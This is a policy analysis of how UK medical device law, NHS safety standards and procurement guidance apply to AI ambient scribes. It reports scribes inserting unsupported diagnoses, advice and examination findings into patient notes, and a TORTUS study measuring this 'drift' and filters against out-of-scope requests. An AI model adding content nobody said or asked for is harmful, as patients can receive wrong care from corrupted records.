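A false entry can affect a patient long after the appointment. In 2025, an NHS patient was invited to a diabetes screening appointment he did not need, because an AI tool had generated a set of false diagnoses for him. Ben Jeeves, a physiotherapist who is also chief clinical information officer at the scribe supplier T-Pro, mentions the case in a blog post on scribe errors and credits the story to Fortune. The tool summarised medical records and had not listened to a consultation, so it was not a scribe.

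The case is still relevant because a scribe can make the same mistake. One of the drafts at UC Davis wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. If a British GP missed a similar error and it entered the coded record, it could lead to the same invitation, and the patient might be the one who finally notices the mistake.

Other software can also spread the error. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added AI-written text to old American hospital records and then had language models summarise them. Tentative diagnoses with no support in the record passed into the new summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect this. Because the researchers inserted the text themselves, the experiment shows how errors can spread, but not how often they do. This matters for scribes that draft letters from the patient's record, because a mistake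 in one note could be repeated in the next letter.

A small error rate can produce a large number of faulty records when a health service uses scribes widely. University Hospitals of Leicester and University Hospitals of Northamptonshire expect to use one in about 2.5 million outpatient appointments a year, according to IT Brief UK's *NHS trusts launch major AI voice rollout for clinicians* (2026). That is roughly 48,000 a week. Suppose that 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as at UC Davis, and that clinicians miss one in ten of these errors. The 10% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure. The weekly number of notes that keep a serious error is then:

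48,000 × 0.053 × 0.10 ≈ 254

That is about 13,000 notes a year. A clinician with 100 appointments a week would let one through about every two weeks and might never find out.

The result depends on the 5.3% figure, which comes from 356 drafts by one American product in 2024, and newer scribes may do better. If clinicians missed 2% of the errors, the weekly figure would fall to about 51. A serious error is one that could cause harm, but many would cause none because a later doctor would notice or the patient would speak up. The calculation also doesn't subtract the mistakes that doctors would have made in their own notes. It still shows why a hospital can't judge the risk by asking its doctors whether they have noticed a problem.

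### The HSSIB investigation

HSSIB, the patient safety investigator, opened its investigation on 6 August 2026, eight days after the MHRA published its guidance. It did so because people it consulted, including representatives of national bodies, had raised possible safety problems. It found that national research and roll-out work had focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients, which matches what Shand and Morris found in the published studies. It also saw signs that the NHS's routes for reporting incidents involving AI are not mature enough to show whether new risks are emerging. The very small number of Yellow Card reports about scribes is consistent with that concern.

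The investigators will examine harm to patients, the technology's wider safety risks, and how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable for it. They will use a general framework for AI systems, and they have invited patients, families and staff to describe their experiences. These interviews could uncover errors that never appeared in an edit log or incident report, but they will not measure how often clinicians miss errors.

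The investigation, whose report is due in summer 2027, focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so it will reveal less about general practice, where scribes are also spreading quickly. HTN reports that the NHS in the Midlands has already bought Heidi's scribe for all 1,239 of the region's GP practices.

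## What medical device status requires of a maker

The maker of a medical device must look for errors in use, report the serious ones and warn its customers. The device's risk class determines whether anyone outside the company checks it before it goes on sale. Most of the scribes that the MHRA still treats as devices probably belong in Class IIa, which requires an outside audit. NHS England used to expect ordinary summarisers to be in Class I, but their makers now have no duties under device law.

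### How the classification rules apply to scribes

The UK MDR 2002 takes its risk classes from an annex to the old EU directive, which sorts devices by numbered rules. Software counts as an "active" device, meaning one that runs on power. In its guidance on scribes, the MHRA names Rules 10 and 12 as the most relevant.

Rule 10 covers active devices for diagnosis. Much of it concerns scanners and X-ray equipment, but one part places a device in Class IIa if its maker intends it "to allow direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes". A monitor moves up to Class IIb if it tracks a process such as heart performance or breathing, where a change could put the patient in immediate danger. An ordinary scribe does none of these things. Rule 12 puts all other active devices in Class I. The EU has since written a rule specifically for software, Rule 11, but it does not apply in Great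 Britain.

A scribe's class therefore usually depends on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". For the MHRA, any one of these is enough:

- The product provides the diagnosis of a disease or condition by itself.
- It provides "decisive information for making a diagnosis".
- There are claims that it can perform diagnostic tasks as a clinician would, or support a clinician in performing them.

The wording of Rule 10 also allows a narrower reading, in which "vital physiological processes" limits diagnosis as well as monitoring. Under that reading, a tool that suggested diabetes might not fall into Class IIa. But the MHRA was already using the broader test before it wrote about scribes. The same three conditions appear in its *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*, which covers apps that assess a user's symptoms. The indicative phrases there include "differential diagnosis", meaning a list of possible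 causes, which suggests that a product can allow direct diagnosis without giving a single answer.

The MHRA gives a class for only one kind of scribe. Software provides decisive information and belongs in Class IIa if it calculates the probability that a patient has a disease and its maker intends clinicians to rely on that figure when choosing treatment or managing the patient. Suppose a scribe showed Dr Anand a 70% probability that Martin Cole had diabetes. She would still send him for a blood test, so the figure would not be decisive in the everyday sense, but the scribe would be in Class IIa if its maker intended her to base his care on it.

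### The scribes with no stated class

The MHRA calls four of its nine example products medical devices but does not give their classes, so makers have to apply the classification rules themselves.

The report-writer in Example 9 is almost certainly in Class IIa. It names possible diagnoses for the clinician to accept without seeing the reasoning, which is very close to the MHRA's probability example.

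The classification of the "generated insights" button in Example 6 is slightly more debatable. The MHRA says an indicative diagnosis may be enough for Class IIa when members of the public use the product, which implies that a tentative suggestion to a doctor may not be. A maker could try to stay in Class I on that basis. But it would have to avoid advertising the button as help with diagnosis, and it is hard to see how else to sell a feature that suggests diagnoses.

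If the button only proposed drugs for conditions the doctor had already diagnosed, the scribe would still be a device, because treatment is a medical purpose. But it would apparently fall into Class I, because it would not allow direct diagnosis. That is odd, since a bad drug suggestion can hurt a patient as badly as a bad diagnosis, and quite possibly sooner.

Example 7 is the summariser whose maker claims it "guides diagnosis". That reads like a claim to support a clinician's diagnostic work, which would put the product in Class IIa and make an outside audit compulsory. One sentence of advertising could therefore move a summariser from being unregulated under device law to Class IIa, skipping Class I.

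The agent in Example 8 orders tests without asking anyone. It may never state a diagnosis, but its maker intends it to make decisions that a clinician would otherwise make, and any honest description of it would probably amount to a claim that it does diagnostic work. Class IIa seems right, and is probably the highest class the agent could reach, because neither rule depends on whether a human reviews the output. The most autonomous product in the guidance would therefore share a class with one that only makes suggestions.

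Few scribes fall into Class I. Apart from the treatment-only tool, the most likely candidate is a summariser that saves notes no one has reviewed, if the MHRA decides that such a product is a device.

### Duties in each class

The table lists a maker's main duties in Great Britain. They come from the MHRA's *Guidance on Class I medical devices*, its guide to assessment routes (*Medical devices*), and the surveillance rules that Parliament added to the UK MDR 2002 through *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*.

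| Duty | Class I | Class IIa |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the essential requirements for safety and performance | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the clinical evidence and keep the evaluation up to date | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a technical file, including a risk analysis, for the MHRA to inspect | Yes | Yes |
| Get an approved body's certificate before sale | No | Yes |
| Sign a declaration of conformity and apply the UKCA mark | Yes, on the maker's own authority | Yes, with the mark only after certification |
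| Register the device with the MHRA before sale and pay an annual fee | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a UK representative if the maker is based abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Run a surveillance system that follows a written plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents, investigate them and correct the cause | Yes | Yes |
| Report recalls and other safety fixes, and warn users | Yes | Yes |
| Report a significant rise in incidents that changes the risk analysis | Yes | Yes |
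| Write a regular report on the surveillance results | At least every three years | At least every two years, with a copy to the approved body |
| Keep surveillance records for at least ten years | Yes | Yes |

A maker whose scribe is not a device has none of the duties in the table. It still has other obligations, such as those under data protection law, its contracts and the NHS's own safety standards, but the MHRA cannot use device law to demand its risk analysis or order it to investigate a fault.

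Under *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002*, a foreign maker's representative, called the "UK responsible person", must hold a copy of the technical file and pass on complaints immediately. If the maker breaks its obligations, the representative must end the relationship and tell the government.

To see how the reporting duties work, suppose a supplier updates its language model and the new version sometimes drops penicillin allergies from the notes. An allergic patient receives penicillin, has a severe reaction and spends three days in hospital. The hospital traces the mistake to the note and tells the supplier.

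If the scribe is a device, this is a serious incident, because the rules cover near misses and events that a device causes indirectly. The supplier must report it as soon as it establishes that a link to the scribe is reasonably possible, and within ten days of learning about an unexpected injury this serious. The limit is two days for a serious threat to public health and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The supplier must then investigate and send the MHRA a final report. If it corrects the model to prevent further injuries, it must also assess the risks of the correction, send the MHRA a report and a draft warning notice, and take all reasonable steps to get the notice to every user. It must normally contact the MHRA before making the correction, but it can act first in an emergency.

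If the scribe is not a device, the supplier can correct the model and tell only the hospital that complained, unless its contracts or other rules require more. Other hospitals may have months of notes with missing allergies and no reason to check them. In *AVT* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve expects the HSSIB investigation to concentrate on scribes outside the device regime, which lack this extra surveillance.

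### How much the Class I rule protected patients

The Class I rule gave patients very little protection before a scribe went on sale, because the maker vouched for its own product. The MHRA's *Register medical devices to place on the market* warns that registration is not "any form of accreditation, certification, approval or endorsement", and forbids makers to claim otherwise. The registration fee is £300 a year for each category of device, which would not have deterred a careless company.

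TORTUS is especially scathing about the system. Dom Pimenta, a doctor and the company's co-founder and chief executive, calls Class I "no assurance at all" and says someone could register a vacuum cleaner in it (Pimenta, in *On Becoming a Medical Device*). Doing so would be unlawful unless the vacuum cleaner had a medical purpose, but he is right that a false declaration can go unnoticed. In a separate post, TORTUS says the MHRA lacks the resources to police these declarations, but gives no figures. The MHRA does reserve the right to ask for technical documents before it confirms a registration.

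Makers of Class I devices must run a surveillance system, though no outside body routinely reviews it, and the deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the same as in Class IIa. TORTUS's *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* (2026) overstates the difference between the classes when it lists surveillance for Class I as "None required externally" and for Class IIa as "mandatory vigilance".

Clinical evidence was also a weak point. A Class I maker has to evaluate its device, but can often do so by reviewing published studies instead of running a trial. Few published studies of scribes have measured safety, so a maker could have produced a neat evaluation that contained little evidence of how often its own product omits an allergy.

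The rule was valuable mainly for what it let the MHRA do afterwards. The MHRA could demand a maker's surveillance plan within three working days, tell the maker to investigate a safety concern and expect a report on the result. These powers were fairly new, as the stronger surveillance rules apply to devices supplied from 16 June 2025, a week after NHS England told the health service to stop using non-compliant scribes. According to the MHRA's *Requirements of the manufacturer's PMS system*, makers of Class I devices already on sale had three years from that date to write their first surveillance report, and need to send it to the MHRA only on request. No maker of a Class I scribe would have had to finish a report before June 2028, so the Class I rule ended before this requirement was properly tested.

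Even a conscientious maker can report only the incidents it knows about. If a clinician signs a note without noticing a missing allergy, and nobody later connects the patient's reaction with the note, the maker has nothing to report. The surveillance plan is supposed to help by making the maker actively collect users' experiences, but these are the errors users are worst at spotting. Dropping the Class I rule therefore deprived patients of a useful system for dealing with known faults, but probably made much less difference to the errors nobody noticed.

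### TORTUS's certificate

TORTUS announced on 1 July 2026 that it had become the first scribe with UK Class IIa certification. The approved body, Scarlet, had issued the certificate on 24 June, five weeks before the MHRA published its guidance. The certificate runs until June 2031, subject to periodic surveillance.

The maker of a Class IIa device can choose between several kinds of assessment, including tests of each product or batch and an audit of final inspection. TORTUS chose an audit of its full quality assurance system, which covers how it designs, tests, releases and monitors the software. TORTUS says Scarlet also reviewed the technical, clinical and safety evidence. Pimenta writes that every claim about the accuracy of transcripts, codes and decision support needed evidence that an auditor could examine.

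The company puts the cost at about £1.5 million. It gives the time taken as two years on one page and eighteen months on another. It says the work involved between 130 and 136 documents, around 5,000 pages and four major external audits. It also built a system to track hallucinations and omissions while the scribe is in use.

In its press release, TORTUS (2026) says Scarlet examined the product against "the highest level of assurance available". This overstates the scrutiny, because Class III devices also need an examination of the design dossier, which this certificate excludes. The release also reports how much time clinicians saved but gives no error rates. A hospital can infer that an auditor found the evidence adequate, but it can't tell how often the notes are wrong.

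TORTUS's certificate describes it as "a clinical decision support tool" that assists clinicians "in the diagnostic pathway". It does this by producing transcripts, summaries, notes, letters and codes, and it does not independently diagnose or recommend treatment. In its examples, the MHRA treats most of these outputs as administrative. TORTUS is legally distinct mainly because its maker claims that they support diagnosis. This claim makes it the closest real product to Example 7, though TORTUS's maker, unlike the one in that example, has shown its evidence to an auditor.

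TORTUS also used the system it now criticises when it declared its product a Class I device. By the time of the announcement, the product had been used in the care of more than 2.5 million patients, and almost all of that care must have taken place before Scarlet issued the certificate.

### Whether hospitals should insist on Class IIa

Pimenta's *How to buy AVT* (TORTUS, 2026), written after the guidance came out, advises NHS buyers to choose a Class IIa scribe. Pimenta declares his conflict of interest and invites readers to discount his advice. They have good reason to, since his company holds a Class IIa certificate and nearly all its competitors lack one.

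His best argument is that certification avoids duplicated work. An approved body examines a product once, whereas more than 200 NHS trusts and thousands of GP practices would each have to check an uncertified scribe themselves, without access to its inner workings. He estimates that one trust would need the equivalent of two to three full-time staff plus outside help, at a six-figure cost every year. Even at £100,000 each, 200 trusts would spend £20 million a year. If the 23 other suppliers on NHS England's registry each paid what TORTUS did, they would spend £34.5 million in total, most of it only once.

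On these figures, certifying every supplier would cost less than two years of local checking. But Pimenta gives no source for the staffing estimate, and even with certified suppliers, hospitals would still have to train their staff and make sure clinicians review the notes.

Pimenta also argues that certification spreads responsibility. He writes that the approved body "carries the liability alongside the manufacturer", which makes it sound as though Scarlet would help compensate an injured patient. The surveillance rules require approved bodies to review safety information and decide whether a certificate should stand, but not to compensate patients. TORTUS's *What Class IIa AVT means for your organisation* more carefully says that the approved body stakes its accreditation on the assessment, and tells buyers to distrust any suggestion that certification removes their own duty of care.

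The case against insisting on Class IIa, which Pimenta himself sets out fairly, is that it would keep good products out of the NHS. A review takes 12 to 18 months, which can delay useful features, and the cost favours well-funded, established companies. If a scribe only drafts notes that a clinician reads, edits and signs, the expense could reasonably seem disproportionate to the risk. TORTUS also says only a handful of approved bodies can assess medical software, so a rush of scribe makers would probably lengthen the wait.

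He replies that "the barrier is the point", and that the weakest part of the opposing case is the assumption that clinicians read everything. The evidence on automation bias gives him good reason to worry that they don't. But his own certificate relies on the same safeguard, since a clinician must review and approve every output before it enters the record. Audited software has a real advantage over an unaudited product, because an audit can check whether the maker designed and tested it with inattentive users in mind, but a tired doctor may still not read the note.

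For a hospital buying a plain summariser, a Class IIa certificate is good evidence of a well-run supplier, but not enough reason to exclude suppliers without one. A better condition would require every bidder to provide measured error rates and accept a contractual duty to report faults, whatever its product's legal status. Insisting on the UK certificate would also leave almost no competition, since only one of the 24 suppliers on the registry held it when Pimenta wrote his advice. Buyers could widen the field by accepting the European equivalent, which Great Britain recognises for now and which a scribe called Tandem holds, according to iatroX's *UKCA Class IIa Versus EU MDR Class IIa*.

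## When a scribe gains functions or is used beyond its purpose

A scribe can become a medical device after a hospital or GP practice has bought it. Suppose Dr Anand's practice uses a scribe that only writes summaries, and the note of Martin Cole's appointment ends with "Consider type 2 diabetes", although nobody mentioned diabetes. The supplier may have added a feature that suggests diagnoses, Dr Anand may have typed a request for one, or the language model may have generated it without a request. The note is the same in each case, but under the MHRA's guidance only the new feature clearly changes the scribe's legal status.

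### New features

The MHRA tells suppliers to consider device law "with every change of their product", because a scribe launched without a medical purpose can acquire one later. Most updates, such as a new letter template, don't change its purpose. But because the language model inside a scribe can already do much more than write summaries, a supplier can add a diagnosis feature quickly, perhaps just by changing the model's instructions.

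Features that are harmless on their own can also combine into a medical function. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a weight-loss coaching chatbot from Numan, a digital health company. Experts who discussed the chatbot were comfortable with it giving general advice on diet and exercise, but not when it combined a patient's blood results, a memory of earlier conversations and advice tailored to a condition. The MHRA therefore recommends that makers periodically review the whole product as well as each addition.

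The same could happen to a scribe. Separate updates might let it retrieve test results, show them beside older ones, and remind the doctor about empty fields. Each function could pass as record-keeping, but together they might show Dr Anand that Cole's blood sugar has been rising for years and that nobody has followed it up.

### Requests from users

Many scribes let clinicians type extra context or instructions. NHS England warns that users may unintentionally get outputs beyond the product's purpose this way, such as prompts to take action or feedback on the clinician's performance. It wants suppliers to have safeguards against requests for diagnoses, and a usage policy that states what the product is for.

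Older software did not have this problem, because a dictation program with no diagnosis function cannot diagnose anyone, whatever the user types. A language model will usually try to answer a request for a diagnosis unless the supplier prevents it. The supplier has to do this without blocking legitimate requests, such as an instruction to record a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

Under the MHRA's guidance, misuse alone does not give a product a new purpose, so one request from Dr Anand would not change the scribe's status. But the MHRA expects suppliers to guard against foreseeable misuse, and a doctor asking for a likely diagnosis is easily foreseeable. A filter that refuses the request is a design measure, while an instruction in the manual not to ask is only a warning, which the MHRA ranks as the weakest protection.

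The MHRA cannot use device law to enforce that expectation against a supplier whose scribe is not a device. Ignoring it is still risky, because the agency considers what a product actually does and what a reasonable user would expect of it when deciding what the product is for. NHS England also requires suppliers on its registry to have safeguards against misuse.

Misuse can be hard to tell from a feature. The "generated insights" in the MHRA's Example 6 also appear only when the clinician asks for them, but the supplier built that option and showed it to users. If a supplier's training video shows a doctor typing "list the possible diagnoses", the supplier could hardly call the same request misuse.

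A hospital might save such an instruction in a template for all its doctors. The MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device* warns that anyone who uses a device outside its instructions, without the maker's approval, does so at their own risk, and that they or their employer could be liable if a patient is hurt. That advice covers only medical devices, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary summariser. The same document states that a company that re-sterilises a single-use device effectively becomes its manufacturer. Someone could argue by analogy that a hospital whose template turns a summariser into a diagnostic tool has made a new device, but the MHRA has not said this about scribes.

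### Advice nobody asked for

A scribe can also go beyond its purpose without being prompted. Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited, for example, recorded physical examinations during telephone calls. The MHRA says that neither misuse nor an unintended output in itself creates a new purpose. If unintended outputs did, almost any scribe built on a language model could become a medical device by making a mistake.

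In a study it wrote for the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, TORTUS tried to measure how often this happens. The study appears in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), with a disclaimer that it is not MHRA policy. The company split each note into short pieces and checked them against the transcript and anything the clinician had typed. It then used another language model to assess whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. If the model flagged any piece, the note counted as showing "drift".

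TORTUS tested two safeguards, one that blocks improper instructions and one that removes or corrects unsupported text. For the tests, it added instructions to the context box in simulated consultations and reprocessed real consultations in the background without affecting patients' notes. The table gives the percentage of notes with drift.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
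|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Instruction filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Unsupported-text filter only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The unsupported-text filter clearly worked in both the simulations and real use. The instruction filter reduced drift in the simulations but had no statistically significant effect in real use, probably because real clinicians rarely try to make the scribe do something else. On this evidence, a supplier that only filters what users type would miss most of the drift.

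The MHRA's programme report describes the 39% as out-of-scope performance, but the measure covers much more than clinical advice from the scribe. One piece of text counted as drift because it recorded advice the clinician had not given, to seek help if symptoms worsened. Another stated that a patient had never been exposed to asbestos at work. Both errors could mislead a doctor, but neither is a recommendation to the doctor. In the simulated consultations with both safeguards on, only 0.3% of notes had drift related to a diagnosis and 1% to a prescription.

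TORTUS concludes that drift could move a scribe into the "functional territory" of Class IIa. That may describe the risk fairly, but the conclusion doesn't follow in law, because the MHRA treats outputs caused by drift as failures to control, not as new purposes.

TORTUS also raises the harder question of how to treat outputs that a supplier knows about and tolerates. Suppose a supplier discovers that its scribe often adds "consider diabetes" and leaves it alone because doctors find it useful. The MHRA has not said when tolerating an output amounts to intending it. The supplier could point out that its labelling, instructions and advertising never mention the suggestions. But once it has decided to keep them, it can't plausibly call them unintended, and the MHRA would have good reason to treat them as part of the product's purpose.

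### The AI Airlock workshop

On 5 February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on how to keep AI products within their intended purpose. The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, helped run it and drafted the workshop report. Delegates included clinicians, academics, AI specialists, patient representatives and staff from the MHRA, NHS England and NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS. They discussed two products, Numan's chatbot and TORTUS. The MHRA states that the report is not its policy, so a supplier cannot rely on it as a reading of the law.

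The question about TORTUS was when helping with documentation becomes helping with clinical decisions. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* says that this change could have moved the product from Class I to Class IIa, but that there was no established benchmark for AI documentation systems.

Delegates listed wording that tends to suggest a medical purpose when it appears in a maker's description of its product:

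- verbs such as "diagnose", "assess", "analyse", "evaluate", "screen" and "prescribe"
- words for a condition, such as "disease", "disorder", "syndrome" and "abnormality"
- descriptions of outputs that tell the user about a change of dose or treatment, or predict a risk linked to a condition.

The MHRA accepted that a single word does not settle whether a scribe is a medical device. Its list of words included "reduce", for example, and almost every scribe maker promises to reduce paperwork. It also advised makers to be careful with names, since calling a non-clinical tool a "Clinical Companion" could imply a medical purpose.

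Some of their views would be unsafe to follow now. Delegates thought that "You may have this disease" did not point to a medical device, because the wording leaves the decision to the user. In its July guidance, the MHRA treats scribes that merely suggest diagnoses as devices, so adding "may" would not help a supplier. According to the MHRA's programme report, the delegates gave weight to wording and disclaimers when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but relied much more on what a product did when they considered specific scenarios.

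The discussion of TORTUS produced the term "reliance bias paradox" for the possibility that clinicians stop checking a scribe's notes because it has proved accurate. This matters especially when a scribe changes, because a doctor who has approved hundreds of good summaries may not notice that an updated scribe has started adding advice. The resulting error can be more serious if the scribe is closely connected to the patient record. In its programme report, the MHRA suggests that how long clinicians spend reviewing notes and how much they edit them could show whether they are still checking properly.

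Delegates preferred technical limits over disclaimers, such as disabling diagnostic outputs in products not meant to diagnose. But they recognised that strict limits might make a product less attractive, while general-purpose chatbots may have no such limits. A doctor whose scribe can't suggest a diagnosis can paste the note into a chatbot, which might be no safer and worse for the patient's privacy.

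They also proposed a "Disqualification Statement", in which the maker of a product close to being a medical device would explain why it is not one and how it prevents new functions from creeping in. The MHRA would not enforce these statements, and it did not include the idea in its July guidance. A statement would still help a buyer, who could compare it with each update. But the maker would be judging its own product, as it does in Class I, and delegates were already worried that companies used Class I registration as a mark of quality. A published statement could also be mistaken for one.

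### A guideline feature that arrives in November

Suppose Dr Anand's practice buys a scribe in August 2026. It summarises consultations for her to review, so it is not a medical device and its supplier has not registered it with the MHRA. In November an automatic update adds a panel headed "Relevant guidelines". TORTUS lists guideline recommendations among the functions scribes may gain in future, so the change is realistic.

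The panel's legal status depends on what the supplier designed it to do. These answers are probable rather than certain, because none of the MHRA's nine examples covers a guideline feature.

| What the panel shows after Cole's appointment | Probable status | What the supplier must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| The standard guideline on high blood pressure, because Dr Anand named the condition | Not a device | Check that the purpose has not changed |
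| "Consider adding a second blood pressure drug" | Device, probably Class I | Meet the Class I duties, including registration |
| "Thirst, tiredness and passing urine at night: test for diabetes" | Device, probably Class IIa | Meet the Class IIa duties, including certification by an approved body |

A panel that only shows the standard guideline provides reference information, and Dr Anand still has to decide how the guideline applies to Cole. The panel no longer fits Example 2, because the guideline's text goes beyond what she and Cole discussed, but it closely resembles the tool in Example 4, which matches terms somebody used with reference information. The other two versions apply the guideline to Cole and recommend what to do, much like the follow-up and treatment options in Example 6. If one panel did all three, the diabetes suggestion would probably put it in Class IIa.

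The supplier is responsible for noticing that the product's status may have changed, and should do so before it releases the update. The MHRA is unlikely to notice by itself, because it has no registration for this scribe.

NHS England also tells organisations that adopt scribes, such as the practice, to review changes in functionality that might alter a product's regulatory status. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA set the same expectation for the boards of NHS trusts and regional health bodies, and ask for contract rights that apply when the supplier updates its model. But a practice can review only the changes it knows about. If the supplier doesn't announce the update, Dr Anand may be the first to see the panel, so she needs to know whom to tell.

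The practice should then ask the supplier for its written assessment, compare that with the sales material, and check whether the product is now registered. Switching the panel off until the supplier answers would be sensible. The practice should not accept the supplier's explanation that the panel is "for information only" if the panel recommends a diabetes test for a particular patient.

If the panel needs Class IIa certification, the supplier cannot lawfully offer the panel in November unless it is already certified. A planned system of pre-agreed changes for certified devices would not solve this, because those changes must keep a device within its intended use, according to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*.

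The supplier could withdraw the panel or limit it to showing the guideline's text. It could also separate the panel from the summariser and seek certification for the panel alone, relying on the CJEU's ruling in *Snitem*. The update would not retroactively make the August version a device, so the practice could keep using the summariser without the panel.

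## Who answers for a scribe that is not a medical device

If Dr Anand's practice keeps its plain summariser, the supplier has no obligations to the MHRA under device law. In England, NHS safety standards, data protection law and the law of negligence still apply. Together they overlap with much of device law, but they leave most of the work to the organisation that uses the scribe, and no national body routinely checks that the safety work has been done.

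### The rules that still apply

NHS England maintains two clinical safety standards that apply to software whether or not it is a medical device. Suppliers must meet DCB0129, and organisations that use the software must meet DCB0160. Both date from 2018 and have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, as HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* explains.

Under DCB0129, the supplier works out how its product could harm patients and records each hazard, and the measures taken against it, in a hazard log. It also writes a safety case with the evidence that the product is safe to release. The buyer then uses these documents to do the same exercise for its own setting. For example, a supplier might record that its scribe could leave allergies out of a note, and Dr Anand's practice would have to consider whether its temporary doctors know about the problem.

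A clinical safety officer leads this work for the organisation. SSLMCs advise GP practices that the officer needs professional registration and training in DCB0160. A small practice may have nobody suitable, and NHS England suggests it seek help from its integrated care board (ICB), which plans local NHS services.

The supplier also completes the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the NHS's baseline assessment for digital products. Besides clinical safety, it covers matters such as whether the software works with other systems and is accessible to people with disabilities. The buyer should read the answers, because NHS England checks little more than whether the supplier has submitted them.

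Data protection is mainly the job of the organisation using the scribe. Before using it, the organisation has to complete a data protection impact assessment of the risks to patients' personal data. It also has to tell patients what the scribe records, what it produces, who will use the output and how it will be stored, and give them a chance to object. Under NHS England guidance from spring 2026, reported by Digital Health, patients don't need to give explicit consent when the scribe supports their own care. So Martin Cole doesn't have to sign a form, but he should know about the recording before it starts.

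The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health and social care providers in England but does not approve scribes. Its inspectors may check whether a provider has introduced a technology safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report problems.

These rules also apply during trials, which NHS England limits to four months. After the launch, the organisation should audit the notes and collect performance data independently of the supplier. NHS England's guidance still assumes that the supplier will also carry out post-market surveillance. The supplier of a plain summariser no longer has that duty under device law, so a buyer that wants the supplier to monitor the product has to rely on DCB0129 and the contract.

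### Whether the registry still requires Class I

NHS England's notice about its supplier registry contradicts itself. Its opening paragraph still states that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", but its list of what suppliers must demonstrate no longer includes Class I registration or evidence of post-market surveillance. Both were in the February 2026 version, and NHS England removed them in the version it published on 29 July 2026, the day of the MHRA's guidance.

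Commentators have drawn different conclusions about registration. York (2026), writing for the consultancy 8fold Governance in *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026*, tells suppliers that the registry no longer requires evidence of MHRA registration for every product. Bird & Bird's *Ambient Scribing in the NHS* says that products "will generally need to be registered as a medical device", but also that registration is required only where applicable.

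York is almost certainly right. NHS England removed the specific requirement and asks in its main guidance for MHRA registration only "as applicable". The sentence at the top of the notice is identical to the one in the February version, so it looks like a leftover. Enforcing it would also make no sense, because suppliers would have to register products as devices even though the MHRA says they are not.

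Trusts and ICBs can still make device status a condition of purchase, as techUK points out. But a supplier can't register a scribe that only summarises as a Class I device just because a customer requires it, since the product has no medical purpose. The supplier would first have to give it one, and a claim to support diagnosis would probably put it in Class IIa. A trust that insists on device status will therefore probably have to choose from the few suppliers with Class IIa certificates, or those that have kept a Class I registration they may no longer be entitled to.

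NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers on 8 October 2026. It opened in January with 19, when more than a hundred firms were thought to be competing in the market, according to a news story reproduced by Patient Safety Learning.

One listed product is called Clinical Companion, which the MHRA had used as an example of a name that could imply a medical purpose. The name alone doesn't make the product a device, but a buyer should ask the supplier about it.

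### What the joint letter asks of boards

The joint letter that Thompson and Tallon sent on 29 July 2026 sets out 18 expectations of boards and executive teams. These expectations apply to every scribe, whether or not it is a medical device.

| Heading in the letter | What boards should make sure of |
|---|---|
| Oversight and accountability (3) | Users review and approve the output before anyone relies on it for care. Staff keep using their professional judgement. Everyone knows who is accountable for decisions based on the output. |
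| Local governance (3) | Clinical safety, data protection and technical checks support the roll-out. The organisation understands what the product is for and what it can do. It reviews changes that could alter the product's legal status. |
| Staff training and awareness (3) | Staff learn what the scribe can and cannot do. They know that its output may be wrong. Safe use is part of their normal routine. |
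| Risk management (5) | The organisation considers privacy, consent, the quality of information and automation bias. Staff know how to report incidents. The organisation shares what it learns. It is clear who reviews and uses the output. Someone monitors risks, benefits and results. |
| Commercial and procurement (4) | Buyers assess safety, data protection, cyber security, compatibility with other systems and legal compliance. They plan for future functions. They investigate the product's limits. The contract lets them monitor performance, audit the supplier and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. |

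This is a sensible list, but the letter gives boards no standard to measure themselves against. It sets no acceptable error rate or deadline and does not require boards to report back. A board could satisfy the first expectation by adopting a policy that clinicians must check every note, without finding out whether they do. Thompson and Tallon addressed the letter to trusts, ICBs and NHS England's regional teams, so Dr Anand's practice would hear of it only if somebody passed it on.

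The expectation about model updates is the hardest to meet, because a hospital cannot inspect the model. The hospital could run the same test consultations through the scribe after each update, but only if it knew an update had happened. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of updates.

Pimenta, the chief executive of TORTUS, goes through all 18 expectations and argues that an approved body already covers most of them for a Class IIa scribe. He has a point about model changes and the evidence for a product's accuracy, but elsewhere he overstates the difference between scribes that are devices and those that are not. For example, he writes that a trust buying a scribe that is not a device must prepare its safety case "largely unaided", but DCB0129 requires every supplier to hand over its own safety documents.

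Independent companies can meet the letter's requirement that scribes connect fully to the patient record, because NHS England accepts connections added by an outside supplier. But the requirement gives an advantage to companies that already supply hospitals' record systems, because they can offer a scribe as an extra feature.

A connected scribe may also be easier to extend later, but Pimenta warns that a hospital can't safely add certified decision support to an uncertified scribe, because nobody has verified the notes the new software would rely on. The CJEU's ruling in *Snitem* allows a maker to treat a medical module separately, but an approved body could reasonably want evidence that the module's input was accurate.

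### The national roll-out

NHS England had already used its three-year planning framework to tell NHS organisations to deploy scribes "at pace", according to its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*.

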